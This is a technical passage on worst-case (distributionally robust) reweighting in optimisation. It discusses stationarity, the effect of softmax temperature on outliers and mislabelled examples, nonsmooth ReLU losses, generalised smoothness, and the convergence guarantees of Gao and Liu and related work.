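Gao and Liu plot ‖∇Φ‖ for the regularised worst case on nine datasets of 768 to 581,012 examples. On most datasets, their method with one sample per step did about as well per iteration as a rival that used 50, so it needed far fewer gradient evaluations. Its curves were also steadier. Plain stochastic descent ascent, also with 50 samples, did worse on most datasets. The model is a linear classifier with a mildly nonconvex penalty on its parameters. The opponent's penalty is the quadratic one from the earlier reweighting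 experiments, which keeps training close to the average case.

### A small gradient with a high loss

In that experiment, a small gradient does not show that the model has fit the data. Gao and Liu's objective divides the weighted loss by the number of examples N, even though the weights already sum to 1. On a9a, which has 32,561 examples and 123 features that are all 0 or 1, the gradient of the loss therefore has a magnitude of at most about 0.0002. The parameter penalty has a curvature of 0.02 near zero, so the two gradients cancel exactly at a point less than 0.01 from x = 0. Every example's loss there is still close to log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from giving both classes equal probability.

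Neural networks have such points for a different reason. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), used in many networks, outputs max(w, 0) for an input w. Suppose the target is 1 and the loss is (1 − max(w, 0))². The loss is zero at w = 1, but for every negative w it is 1 and its gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there never moves. If all n losses behave this way, no choice of weights on the losses helps.

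Ruling this out takes an extra assumption, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality behind RECOVER's guarantee. Qi and colleagues prove this inequality for ReLU networks, but only in a region around the random starting point. That region shrinks as the dataset and the depth grow and as the smallest softmax weight falls, so a low temperature weakens the result.

Some theorems also leave open whether the largest loss is nearly stationary at a typical step. Qian and colleagues bound the average gradient in x at the weights the opponent held, and separately show that those weights did nearly as well over the whole run as the best fixed weights. Suppose the two losses are x and −x, and x drifts slowly from 1 to −1 while the weights stay almost equal. The x-gradients are tiny, and no fixed weights would have done better, because any fixed weights lose in one half of the run what they gain in the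 other. Both bounds hold, yet at most steps the largest loss |x| has a slope of magnitude 1 and x is far from the minimum.

### Outliers and mislabelled examples

The maximising player's weights depend only on the losses, so they do not distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 0.1 and one mislabelled example has a loss of 5. Softmax gives the mislabelled example 0.3 per cent of the weight at τ = 5, 12 per cent at τ = 1 and 95 per cent at τ = 0.5. Guaranteeing a value error of at most 0.1 for 1,000 losses requires τ ≈ 0.014, at which the other 999 examples have practically no influence. Making τ small enough for a stationary point of Φ_τ to be informative about the largest loss therefore also lets the outlier dominate training.

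Qian and colleagues raise the same concern about whole sources of data, since one source that does much worse than the rest takes all the weight in the unpenalised problem. Weighting sources instead of examples keeps a single error from dominating, because an example with a loss of 5 among 1,000 adds only 0.005 to their average. It doesn't help when training can't fix what makes a source hard. If one source's loss can't go below 0.5, minimising the largest loss doesn't push any other source's loss below 0.5. A positive temperature does, since every source keeps some weight. In their test with increasingly noisy copies of the pet photographs, the penalised method lowered the training loss on the worst copy and left the loss on the best almost unchanged.

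A minimum weight is a common safeguard that keeps any bin from being ignored, but limiting the damage from an outlier requires an upper limit. Panaganti and colleagues mix 1 per cent of uniform weight into the opponent's distribution, so each of ten bins gets at least 0.1 per cent, but one bin could still get 99.1 per cent. Their code also caps the multiplier for each problem at 15, and the softplus method has a built-in upper limit.

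Neither kind of limit makes the worst-case objective suitable for data with many wrong labels. If 50 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and no example can have more than 10 per cent of the weight, ten mislabelled examples can still receive all of it.

### Kinks in the network, and gradients that grow

Most of the convergence rates assume that the loss gradients are Lipschitz in x. A ReLU network breaks this assumption. In the example above, the slope of the loss jumps from 0 to −2 as w passes zero, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant L.

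Lin and colleagues' theorems for nonsmooth losses require on the order of ε⁻⁶ stochastic gradients when the opponent's problem is strongly concave, compared with ε⁻⁴ in the smooth case. They also require weak convexity in x, which rules out upside-down kinks such as a drop in slope from 0 to −2. Adding a quadratic to the loss doesn't remove such a kink, so the theorems don't cover this one-unit network. Smooth activation functions, which many recent language models use, avoid the kinks.

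A smooth network can still have curvature that grows without limit, and the results on generalised smoothness address that. Instead of one constant, they allow

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(u′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇f(u)‖)·‖u − u′‖

for points u and u′ that are close together. Gao and Liu impose this separately on the model's and the opponent's gradients. The function x⁴ shows the difference. Its curvature, 12x², has no upper limit, but it is never more than 12 plus three times the size of the slope, 4x³. The condition lets the curvature be large where the gradient is large, and a method that moves a fixed distance at every step, as theirs does, can't overshoot badly there.

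In an earlier result by Xian and co-workers, the number of gradients needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is proportional to ε⁻⁴δ⁻⁴. When δ is 0.01, the factor δ⁻⁴ is 100 million. Gao and Liu replace that factor with a logarithm, which is about 9 when ε is also 0.01.

Their guarantee is much weaker for the average over all runs. The bound on the average gradient norm falls only as T^(−1/7) after T steps, so reaching 0.01 takes on the order of 10¹⁴ steps. In a few runs the opponent's weights stray too far from the best reply, into a region where the smoothness condition no longer controls the model's gradient. A high-probability guarantee can exclude those runs, but an average has to include them. The proof also requires the weights to start close to the best reply. In reweighting this is easy, because one pass over the losses is enough to compute the best weights for the starting model.
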